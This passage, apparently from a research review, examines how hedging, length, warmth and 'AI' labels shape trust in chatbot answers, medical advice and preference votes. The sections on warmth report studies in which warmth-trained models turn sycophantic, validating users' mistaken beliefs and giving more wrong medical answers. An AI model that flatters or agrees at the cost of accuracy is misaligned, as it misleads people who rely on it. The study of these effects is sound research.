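|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
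| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. "It's most likely" implies that the answer could be wrong, yet people relied on it as often as on "I'm pretty confident it's". This fits Gaertig and Simmons's findings, since the phrase describes the answer and not the speaker's state of mind.

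*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether such phrases work the same way in other languages. The participants were 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. They saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, half in English and half in their other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of the AI's reply, for example "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Withholding the answer isolates the effect of wording almost perfectly, but it probably also exaggerates that effect, because people had no other information to judge by.

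When the reply opened with a strong expression of certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, and the same participants gave hedges less weight in Japanese than in English. Listeners learn less from a hedge that most speakers add out of politeness. Japanese readers may therefore need a stronger warning than a direct translation of the English one, and a developer who tested hedges only on English speakers would overestimate how well they work in Japanese.

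Rathi and colleagues combine these figures with the models' error rates. If r is the share of strongly worded answers that people rely on, and e is the share of those answers that are wrong, the risk of relying on a wrong one is r × e. For GPT-4o, this is 0.663 × 0.113, or about 7.5%, in English and 0.789 × 0.149, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. It also takes r from geography trivia and e from an academic multiple-choice test. Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4o, so e has probably fallen, but there is no obvious reason for r to have changed.

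People also tended to rely on plain phrases such as "The answer is" even more than on strong expressions of certainty. This matters because most chatbot answers contain no such expressions. A plain "Ibuprofen is safe with your blood pressure tablets" may well sound surer than "I'm certain that ibuprofen is safe", because "I'm certain" raises the possibility of doubt.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on medical questions. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most participants also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. The engine hedged half of its answers in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), hedged half impersonally for another ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."), and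 never hedged for a third group.

People who saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", were less confident in the engine and less likely to agree with it than people who saw no hedges, and they answered more questions correctly. Further analysis suggested that they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance. The hedges that lowered people's confidence most also protected them best, so raters who mark down "I'm not sure" may be penalizing a useful warning.

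This benefit depends on how often the engine is wrong. Suppose people who do their own research get 70% of these questions right. They gain by ignoring an engine that is right half the time, but they would lose by ignoring one that is right 95% of the time, as a current chatbot might be. Kim and colleagues also hedged right and wrong answers alike, to measure the effect of the hedge itself. Hedging only the wrong answers would warn people without discouraging them from relying on correct ones.

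The effect of a hedge depends on its wording. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". A first-person phrase can convey conviction or ignorance, and "I'm not sure" clearly conveys ignorance.

### Learning that the chatbot was right or wrong

Tenney and colleagues' witnesses lost credibility when their mistakes came out. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, looked for the same pattern with chatbots in a June 2025 experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving either a right or a wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose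 of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a chat bubble or a sentence in the answer itself, such as a remark that not all the sources agreed. People rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. The difference is small (d of about 0.17, or a win rate of roughly 55%), but it is the same as the difference between right and wrong answers, which also scored 3.77 and 3.62.

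Participants then learned whether the chatbot had been right. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 on average if it had been right and fell by 1.42 if it had been wrong. Different kinds of signal had produced slightly different levels of trust beforehand, but these differences disappeared. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 after a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one.

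That resembles the confident witness's loss of credibility, but it is weaker evidence. High-confidence answers had made a better first impression, so trust in them had further to fall. The larger drop alone doesn't show that they ended up less trusted than low-confidence answers, whereas the confident witness in Tenney and colleagues' experiment did end up less credible than the unconfident one. Each participant who rated the answers also saw only one and had nothing to decide. Someone who had taken the wrong dose might react more strongly.

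People trusted medical answers less than the others both before and after they learned the truth. Before they knew, they rated medical answers 3.60 for accuracy, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for maths. This caution did not seem to help them spot the wrong dose, since the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was not detectably wider for medicine than for the other topics. The paper suggests that confidence signals had less effect on medical questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on ratings did not differ significantly between topics. All the medical answers, right and wrong, told people to consult a healthcare professional, which may have added to the scepticism.

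People say they want such signals. In a survey of 1,000 US users for the same paper, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, 77% said so for legal advice and 72% for financial decisions. But one of the paper's eight interviewees said that a very confident chatbot must already have checked its answer ("you double-checked, you verified"), so there would be no need to check it again. Sah and colleagues found the same reaction, which is a mistake if only the wording is confident.

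### When a hedge loses votes

People who rate answers for preference training are usually in the position of Sah and colleagues' second group. They seldom learn how the advice turned out, and they may not be paid for the time it takes to check. A mistake that would ruin a confident adviser's reputation doesn't lower a confident answer's rating if the rater misses it. Users may later lose trust in the chatbot when they discover its errors, but by then the rater's vote is already in the data.

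Raters who can judge the content seem less swayed by confident wording. In Salinas and colleagues' study, a confident tone did not significantly help an answer win law professors' votes. Human judges who have a correct answer to compare against also appear to ignore hedges. Neither result shows that experts resist confident wording on questions they can't answer themselves.

The form of the hedge matters too. The cautious answer in the ibuprofen example could open in three ways:

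- "I'm not sure whether ibuprofen is safe for you."
- "It depends on your kidneys and your other medicines."
- "Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys in some people who take lisinopril, so check with a pharmacist first."

All three tell the reader not to assume ibuprofen is safe. Judging by the research on advisers and doctors, the "not sure" version should lose the most votes, because it is vague and makes the speaker seem ignorant. The version about lisinopril should lose the fewest, because it states a risk firmly and gives a reason. In Bangalore, similar explanations made restrained medical advice much more popular. The result for the "it depends" version is harder to predict. It names the conditions, but a reader who doesn't know how they apply may still feel the question is unanswered.

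Chatbots have not always used the hedges that people accept most readily. Zhou and colleagues counted the expressions of doubt that chat models produced and found that the most common was "I'm not sure", with 2,338 uses, while "I'm not entirely sure" had 748. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. If raters mostly see hedges like these, their votes may reflect a dislike of answers that sound ignorant, and a reward model trained on those votes could learn to give lower scores to expressions of doubt in general.

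## Length, detail and warmth

A hedge adds only a few words to an answer, but changing the answer's length or warmth affects the whole text, so it is harder to do without also changing what the answer says. The clearest evidence on length comes from an experiment that kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came with it.

### Longer explanations of the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answer difficult multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each model first chose an answer and then wrote explanations of it in three lengths and with three levels of expressed confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". In this part of the study, 179 people in the United States each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each one was right.

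People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The versions with no explanation contained only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they did not, a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size.

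The extra words could not have made the answers more accurate, because the models had already chosen their answers. They also didn't help readers spot mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions, a difference probably due to chance. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

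The researchers got the long explanations by giving no instruction about length, so ordinary chatbot answers probably already benefit from this effect. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Current models would do better, so high confidence in their answers would more often be justified, but readers would still need some way to recognise the wrong ones.

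### Adjusting rankings for length

LMArena ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, so a chatbot could climb the ranking partly by writing more. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the site (then called Chatbot Arena), introduced a correction called style control, which it describes in *Does style matter?* (2024).

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that also ties a reward model's scores to raters' choices. Each chatbot has a strength, s, and the chance that chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2 is

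P = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal strengths give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Style control adds a term for length:

P = σ(s₁ − s₂ + γz), where z = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂).

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and γ is the weight of length in the votes. The program estimates γ together with the strengths. If a chatbot wins mainly when its answers are much longer than its rivals', the length term accounts for some of those wins, and the chatbot's estimated strength falls.

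Dividing the length gap by the combined length measures it relative to the size of the answers. If length is counted in words instead of tokens, answer A's 65 words and B's 40 give a z of 0.24. The same 25-word gap between answers of 525 and 500 words gives 0.02. LMSYS then rescales z so that the weights of different features are comparable, and adds similar terms for lists, headings and bold type.

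| Feature | Weight with all four features included | Weight with length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 |

If the rescaling gives every feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of otherwise even comparisons, and an answer with one standard deviation more of all three kinds of formatting would win about 52%. Without length in the formula, the formatting weights become two to four times as large, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting and the weights then include some of the effect of length.

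The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. These models are old, but the results show that a modest effect on each vote can move a model many places when others have similar scores.

Other analyses disagree about which feature matters most. Wu and colleagues, using MedArena data, and Movva and colleagues, using LMArena data, both found a larger role for formatting than LMSYS did. The measures differ, since Movva and colleagues compared answers with and without a feature, while LMSYS counted how much of it each answer had. Length and formatting usually occur together, so no formula can separate their effects very reliably. The evidence that presentation influences votes is stronger than the evidence for how much any one feature contributes.

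Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, reports a more visible effect of length. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with the remaining votes tied. Two answers to a simple question usually differ by far less. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. But slower models may also write better answers, and Scale AI acknowledges that something it did not measure could explain the link.

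A single weight for length may not suit every kind of question. In August 2025 LMArena went back to unadjusted scores for chatbots that search the web because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In November 2025 it added separate rankings for medicine and for law. A weight estimated mostly from ordinary chat could correct too much or too little in those fields, where missing details can matter more.

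Using a model as the rater doesn't avoid the problem. AlpacaEval, which ranks models by having a version of GPT-4 compare their answers, originally didn't correct for length or style. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), AlpacaEval's designers made this choice because human raters showed similar biases. That is reasonable for predicting which answers people will like, but not for finding out which are better.

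### When extra length is worth having

LMSYS warns that it based its correction for length on observed votes and did not assign length at random. Longer answers may also be better, for instance when the extra words set out the reasoning. The correction would then lower a chatbot's score for giving better answers.

There is some evidence that longer answers are slightly more accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, scored several models' answers to factual and medical questions. For each additional 100 characters, the error rate was 0.32 percentage points lower. At that rate, an answer 1,000 characters longer, or about 170 words, would have an error rate about 3 percentage points lower. This advantage is small, and the extra length may not be its cause.

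As a rough test, an extra sentence is useful if deleting it could change what some reader ought to do. Suppose answer B continued, "The risk is higher if you also take a water tablet. Stop and call a doctor if you pass much less urine than usual." These sentences add an exception and a warning sign, and both could affect what someone does. Answer A could grow by the same number of words by describing two stretches for a sore back. The stretches might help, but the reader would be just as exposed to the drug interaction. Style control would treat the two additions alike because it counts tokens, and a lay rater who doesn't know which one matters might do the same.

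Extra caution also helps only if it is correct. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common after one runs into the other and sticks to it. It correctly chose velocity. But when it was told to give a long, unsure explanation, it added the caveat that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A rater who prefers more caveats could reward this false one as easily as a useful warning.

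### How much more empathetic chatbots seem

Warmth has been studied more in medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared how empathetic chatbots' and health professionals' replies were. A chatbot scored significantly higher in 13 of them, and the two exceptions concerned dermatology.

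Thirteen studies, a slightly different set from the 13 above, reported enough data to combine. The pooled difference in empathy ratings was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which is a large effect on a scale that works like Cohen's d. It corresponds to a 73% chance that a chatbot's reply seems more empathetic than a professional's. Howcroft and colleagues equate it to about two points on a ten-point scale.

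The results behind this average vary widely. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. Six of the 13 results show the range.

| Who the chatbot was compared with | Difference in empathy (positive favours the chatbot) |
|---|---|
| Staff who answer patients' complaints | 2.08 |
| Physicians on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | 1.91 |
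| Reception nurses | 0.79 |
| Staff answering internal medicine patients' messages | 0.48 |
| Neurologists | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists | −0.99 |

According to the review, only the internal medicine and dermatology studies used clinicians' replies to their own patients, written with access to the patients' records. Both results are well below the pooled average, and one favours the clinicians. Two studies are too few to establish a rule, but it may be harder for a chatbot to beat a reply from someone who knows the patient than a volunteer's reply to a stranger.

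Fourteen of the 15 studies also measured empathy with unvalidated methods, often a single question such as "Evaluate the level of empathy demonstrated". The exception, the neurology study, used an established ten-question scale and found the smallest difference in favour of a chatbot. But it covered only four common patient emails, so the scale may not explain the smaller difference.

None of the raters in the 15 studies was the patient who had asked the question. Some were clinicians or students, and others were patients standing in for that person. They judged only text, so they missed what a doctor conveys by voice, expression or listening. That matters less for messages, which many clinicians now send, than for consultations. Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine.

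Length also complicates these ratings. In Ayers and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote about four times as much as the physicians. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' replies, but its brief replies did not. Some link between length and empathy is unavoidable, because it takes words to acknowledge that someone is frightened. But if raters also take a long reply as a sign of care, the pooled figure partly measures the effect of length.

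A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that chatbots' replies were generally at least as empathetic as physicians' across eight studies. Some of the eight, including Ayers and colleagues', are also in the earlier review, so the newer one adds fewer than eight studies to the evidence.

Outside medicine, cheerful answers also tend to win votes. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a model classified the tone of chatbots' answers, and "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But in the adjusted ranking formula, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.029, while length had a weight of 0.238. One of the site's examples shows why tone and length are hard to separate. When asked which actor owned a certain Doberman, a chatbot answered that it was James Dean, then wrote more than 200 excited words about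 the dog.

### Warm readers' errors and warm models' errors

Warmth could lead people to wrong answers in two ways. Readers might accept a given mistake more readily when the tone is friendly, and a model that learns to be friendlier might make more mistakes. Testing these possibilities requires different experiments.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, each with a chatbot's suggested answer. Three suggestions were right and three were wrong. Some participants saw the answers in a neutral style, and others saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and "Amazing question!" at the start. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

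When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. The estimated effect implies that someone who would follow half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would follow about 67% of the warm one's. If warmth had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time.

The paper emphasises that warmth made people agree more with the chatbot when it was wrong, but the estimated effect was nearly the same when it was right. By the same calculation, agreement with right answers would rise from 50% to about 66%, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Because the two estimates are so close, the simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. That helps when the chatbot is right but does harm when it is wrong, and warmth had no significant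 effect on accuracy overall.

Warmth also didn't significantly lower people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. One possible reason is that each question had four options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

The comparison may understate the effect of warmth, since participants already rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one. It could also overstate the effect, because the researchers made the warm answers slightly longer by adding an opening and a closing line. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. The evidence that warmth makes readers accept errors is therefore suggestive but weak, and it comes from trivia, not professional advice.

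There is stronger evidence that training a model to be warmer causes errors. Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write this way, and tested them before and after the training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

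The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After warmth training, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which describe the worse cases rather than the average effect on a plain question.

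The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a myth. A warmer model might call coughing an interesting response and present the idea as worth exploring.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the rise in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates changed little or fell. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Length did not explain the rise either. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, and their error rates were still 7 points higher after an adjustment for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had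 a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The kind of warmth the models learned matters, though. The rewritten replies included validating language as well as sympathy and informality, and a model that learns to validate people may easily learn to agree with them. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, so they could have missed subtler softening of corrections in the rest. A doctor can be kind while telling a patient that they are wrong, and training on such replies might not have the same drawback.

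If warmth both raises a chatbot's error rate and makes people more likely to follow its wrong answers, the two effects compound. Suppose a neutral chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and a person follows half of its wrong answers, so 10% of its answers mislead them. If warmth training raises the error rate to 27% and the warm tone raises the share of wrong answers followed to 67%, about 18% will mislead them. These numbers combine results from different models, questions and people, and neither experiment measured both effects.

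Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on examples of warm answers, with no raters choosing between answers. They suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness and so teach models to preserve harmony when the two conflict, but their experiment did not test this. Testing it would require votes in which raters preferred a warmer but wrong answer, and a model trained on those votes.

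## How a label saying "AI" changes ratings of medical advice

Readers judge an answer's warmth and reliability partly by who they think wrote it. In the study by Franke Föyen and colleagues, clinicians preferred advice they thought experts had written, but they were guessing the author, so the study could not establish that this belief affected their ratings. To test whether it does, researchers show everyone the same text, tell randomly chosen groups different things about its author, and compare the ratings. The difference, called the label effect, consistently favours human authors in medicine, but it is smaller than the advantage chatbots gain from the way they write.

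### One text under three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people and published their plans before collecting the data. Participants read four short exchanges, about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, in which a patient asked one question on a digital health platform and received one reply. A third were told that a doctor had written the replies, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor had revised a chatbot's replies. GPT-3.5 had drafted all the replies and a physician had edited and checked them, so only the third description was true.

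In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies labelled as a doctor's more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than those labelled as a chatbot's. By the rough conversion used earlier, each gap corresponds to a win rate of about 58% for the doctor label. The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK by age, gender and ethnicity, gave similar results. Its participants were also asked whether they would follow the advice, and they were less willing when they believed AI was involved (d of at least 0.31, or a win rate of about 59%).

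The labels had no detectable effect on how easy people found the replies to understand. Reis and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not dislike everything about a reply labelled as a chatbot's. People doubted its reliability and care, which are harder to judge from the text than clarity is.

Replies labelled as written by AI and revised by a doctor scored as low as those labelled as coming from a chatbot alone, so a clinic that has doctors check AI drafts may lose some goodwill by admitting it. The wording of the label might reduce that loss. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 patients and community members at Duke to rank five ways of disclosing AI help. The most popular, ranked first by 33%, named the doctor as the writer and mentioned only "the support of automated tools". But people compared the statements side by side, so the ranking doesn't show that the favourite would raise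 ratings of a real message.

At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. This was the study's closest measure of actual behaviour. In the doctor group 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% in the chatbot group and 22.9% in the group with both, differences that chance could explain. People who rated the chatbot's advice lower therefore seemed no less curious about the chatbot. But people can save a link without intending to follow medical advice, and with 410 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a gap of five percentage points.

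### The true author and the stated author

Because every participant read the same replies, that design can't show how the effect of a label compares with the effect of the text. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, by Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (December 2025), measures both. The researchers took 65 of the Reddit questions that Ayers and colleagues had used, with the original replies from physicians and ChatGPT. Each participant imagined being the patient, read one question with one reply, and was told, sometimes falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply.

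Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows.

| | Stated author: chatbot | Stated author: physician |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's text | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician's text | 2.76 | 3.12 |

In both columns, the chatbot's text scores 0.82 points higher than the physician's. In both rows, the physician label adds 0.36 points. The two effects add up, so the most trusted replies were written by ChatGPT but labeled as a physician's. The gains for the other ratings, averaged over the two columns and the two rows in the same way, are as follows.

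| Rating | Gain from the chatbot's text | Gain from the physician label |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Quality of information | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Wanting a doctor to reply like this | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Trust | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| How good the reply was | 0.99 | 0.28 |

On every rating, the text of a reply affected scores at least twice as much as its label. The label's effect did not differ significantly between ChatGPT's replies and the physicians' on any measure. Accurate labels would therefore narrow ChatGPT's lead without reversing it, as they seemed to do for GPT-4o's legal advice. When both were labeled correctly, ChatGPT's replies scored 3.58 for trust, 0.46 higher than the physicians'.

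The estimate of the label effect is less reliable than that of the text effect, because Ruben and colleagues excluded many participants. They recruited 2,484 people and kept 1,454, dropping anyone who failed an attention check, misidentified the stated author or could not summarise the patient's question. Of those kept, 978 had read that a physician wrote the reply and only 476 that a chatbot did. If the researchers split people evenly at the start, they dropped about 62% of the "chatbot" group and 21% of the "physician" group. The people left in the smaller group could be unusually attentive or alert to AI, and either could affect their ratings. The groups that read ChatGPT's text and the physicians' text were nearly equal, at 721 and 733, so the exclusions are less likely to have distorted that comparison.

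Excluding people who missed the label also means that the result estimates the label's effect only on readers who noticed and remembered the stated author. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, 9.4% of those recruited failed a similar check. More people would presumably miss a small notice above a real message, so its average effect would be smaller.

### What ChatGPT's replies contained

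The text had a large effect, but this doesn't show which of its features readers were responding to. Eleven trained students scored the 65 pairs of replies for 13 features, on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Nobody had mentioned chatbots to them, and five or six students scored each reply.

| Feature | Chatbot | Physician | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
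| Attention to what the person had said | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validating emotions | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Emotional and social information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
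| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |

The chatbot's replies validated and reassured more often, but the gaps were wider in hurry, attention, collaboration, follow-up and structure. Several of these take space, so the table partly reflects what a volunteer leaves out of a 50-word reply. Some of the features are also useful, as when answer B in the ibuprofen example encourages follow-up by sending the reader to a pharmacist.

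None of the 13 features concerns accuracy, which Ruben and colleagues leave to future research. They also left out replies that asked the patient for more information (12 of the original 195) because such replies imply a longer conversation. That was reasonable for a study in which each person read a single reply, but such questions can be very valuable, for example when a doctor asks about someone's kidneys before recommending ibuprofen.

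### Messages from a patient's own clinic

Cavalier and colleagues also tested labels in their survey of Duke's patient panel. They labeled each message as written by AI or by a person, or left its author undisclosed. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points out of 5 compared with the human label, a little under half of the AI text's 0.30-point advantage over the clinicians' text. Most people were satisfied with either label, 78% with the AI label and 82% with the human one.

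The researchers found no sign that the seriousness of the message changed the effect of the AI label, though they could have missed a modest difference. They had expected people to mind AI less when they wanted a repeat prescription than when a scan had shown a possible cancer.

In this survey, people rated unlabelled messages about the same as those with a human label, and 0.09 points higher than those with an AI label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise. If so, the gap between the two labels arose because the AI label lowered ratings, not because the human label raised them. Assuming a human author is natural for a message from one's own clinic, but people who open ChatGPT know from the start that they are reading a machine's words.

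*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found the same two effects in a smaller study. In it, 142 people saw answers from health professionals or a language model, with labels that named the source correctly or incorrectly. People trusted the model's answers more than the professionals', but they trusted answers more when these were labelled as human. This held for questions about general health, symptoms and treatment. About 91% of the participants were under 35, so the study provides little evidence about the older people who need most medical advice. In a laboratory follow-up with 40 people, eye movements and some bodily signals, such as heart rate variability, also differed depending on the label. The label may affect how people read an answer as well as how they rate it.

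### Doctors who say they use AI

People also give lower ratings to doctors who use AI. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Some advertisements didn't mention AI, while others described the doctor as using it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives the size of the drop in ratings (d) compared with the advertisement that didn't mention AI.

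| Rating | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Willingness to book an appointment | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

All 12 drops were statistically significant, though most were small by conventional standards. They did not differ significantly between the three uses of AI, although they were generally smallest for administration. Fear of a wrong diagnosis can't explain why people thought less of a doctor who used AI for paperwork. They may have worried about their data or inferred that the doctor also relied on AI elsewhere. The researchers suggest both as possible reasons for scepticism about AI in general. But no group saw an advertisement that mentioned another technology, so part of the drop could be a reaction to a doctor advertising the use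 of any software.

Han and colleagues cite another randomised US survey, from 2025, in which people trusted doctors less and were less inclined to seek their help when the doctors' profiles described AI-assisted diagnosis. Such a label could do harm if it kept someone who needed a doctor from seeing one.

### Empathy from a person and from a machine

An AI label may lower ratings of empathy for a different reason than it lowers ratings of reliability. A drug dose is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but some people may value sympathy only if somebody feels it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described their own emotional situations and received replies. AI had written all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a human. People rated those as more empathetic and supportive,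 and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that AI had helped the supposed human.

The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This suggests that an AI label would lower the ratings of an answer such as A ("Back pain is miserable") more than those of a dry account of kidney function. The inference is tentative because the studies tested emotional support, and Han and colleagues warn against assuming that the findings apply to clinical care.

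People also prefer a human source when they can choose one. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a distressing or happy event, then pick a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" to receive a reply. The labels were accurate. In the first three of four studies, people picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by about 0.9 points out of 7 in the first study and 0.8 in the second.

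In the third study, the human replies came from crisis responders and from other writers whose work had scored well for empathy. The AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points, which suggests that the undergraduates who wrote the earlier replies had set a low standard. But weak human replies do not fully explain AI's higher ratings. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also reports that outside readers preferred AI replies to those of crisis responders, and that telling them who wrote each reply did not reverse the preference.

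The choices and ratings differ partly because participants chose a deck before reading the reply. Their choices reflected what they expected or valued, while their ratings reflected the text. But they chose 16 to 20 times, which gave them a chance to learn that the AI's replies were usually better, and they still leaned towards humans. They also thought the AI had put in more effort. Something other than the quality of the replies seems to have drawn them to humans, and ratings of the text would not capture it.

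### Whether the discount is shrinking

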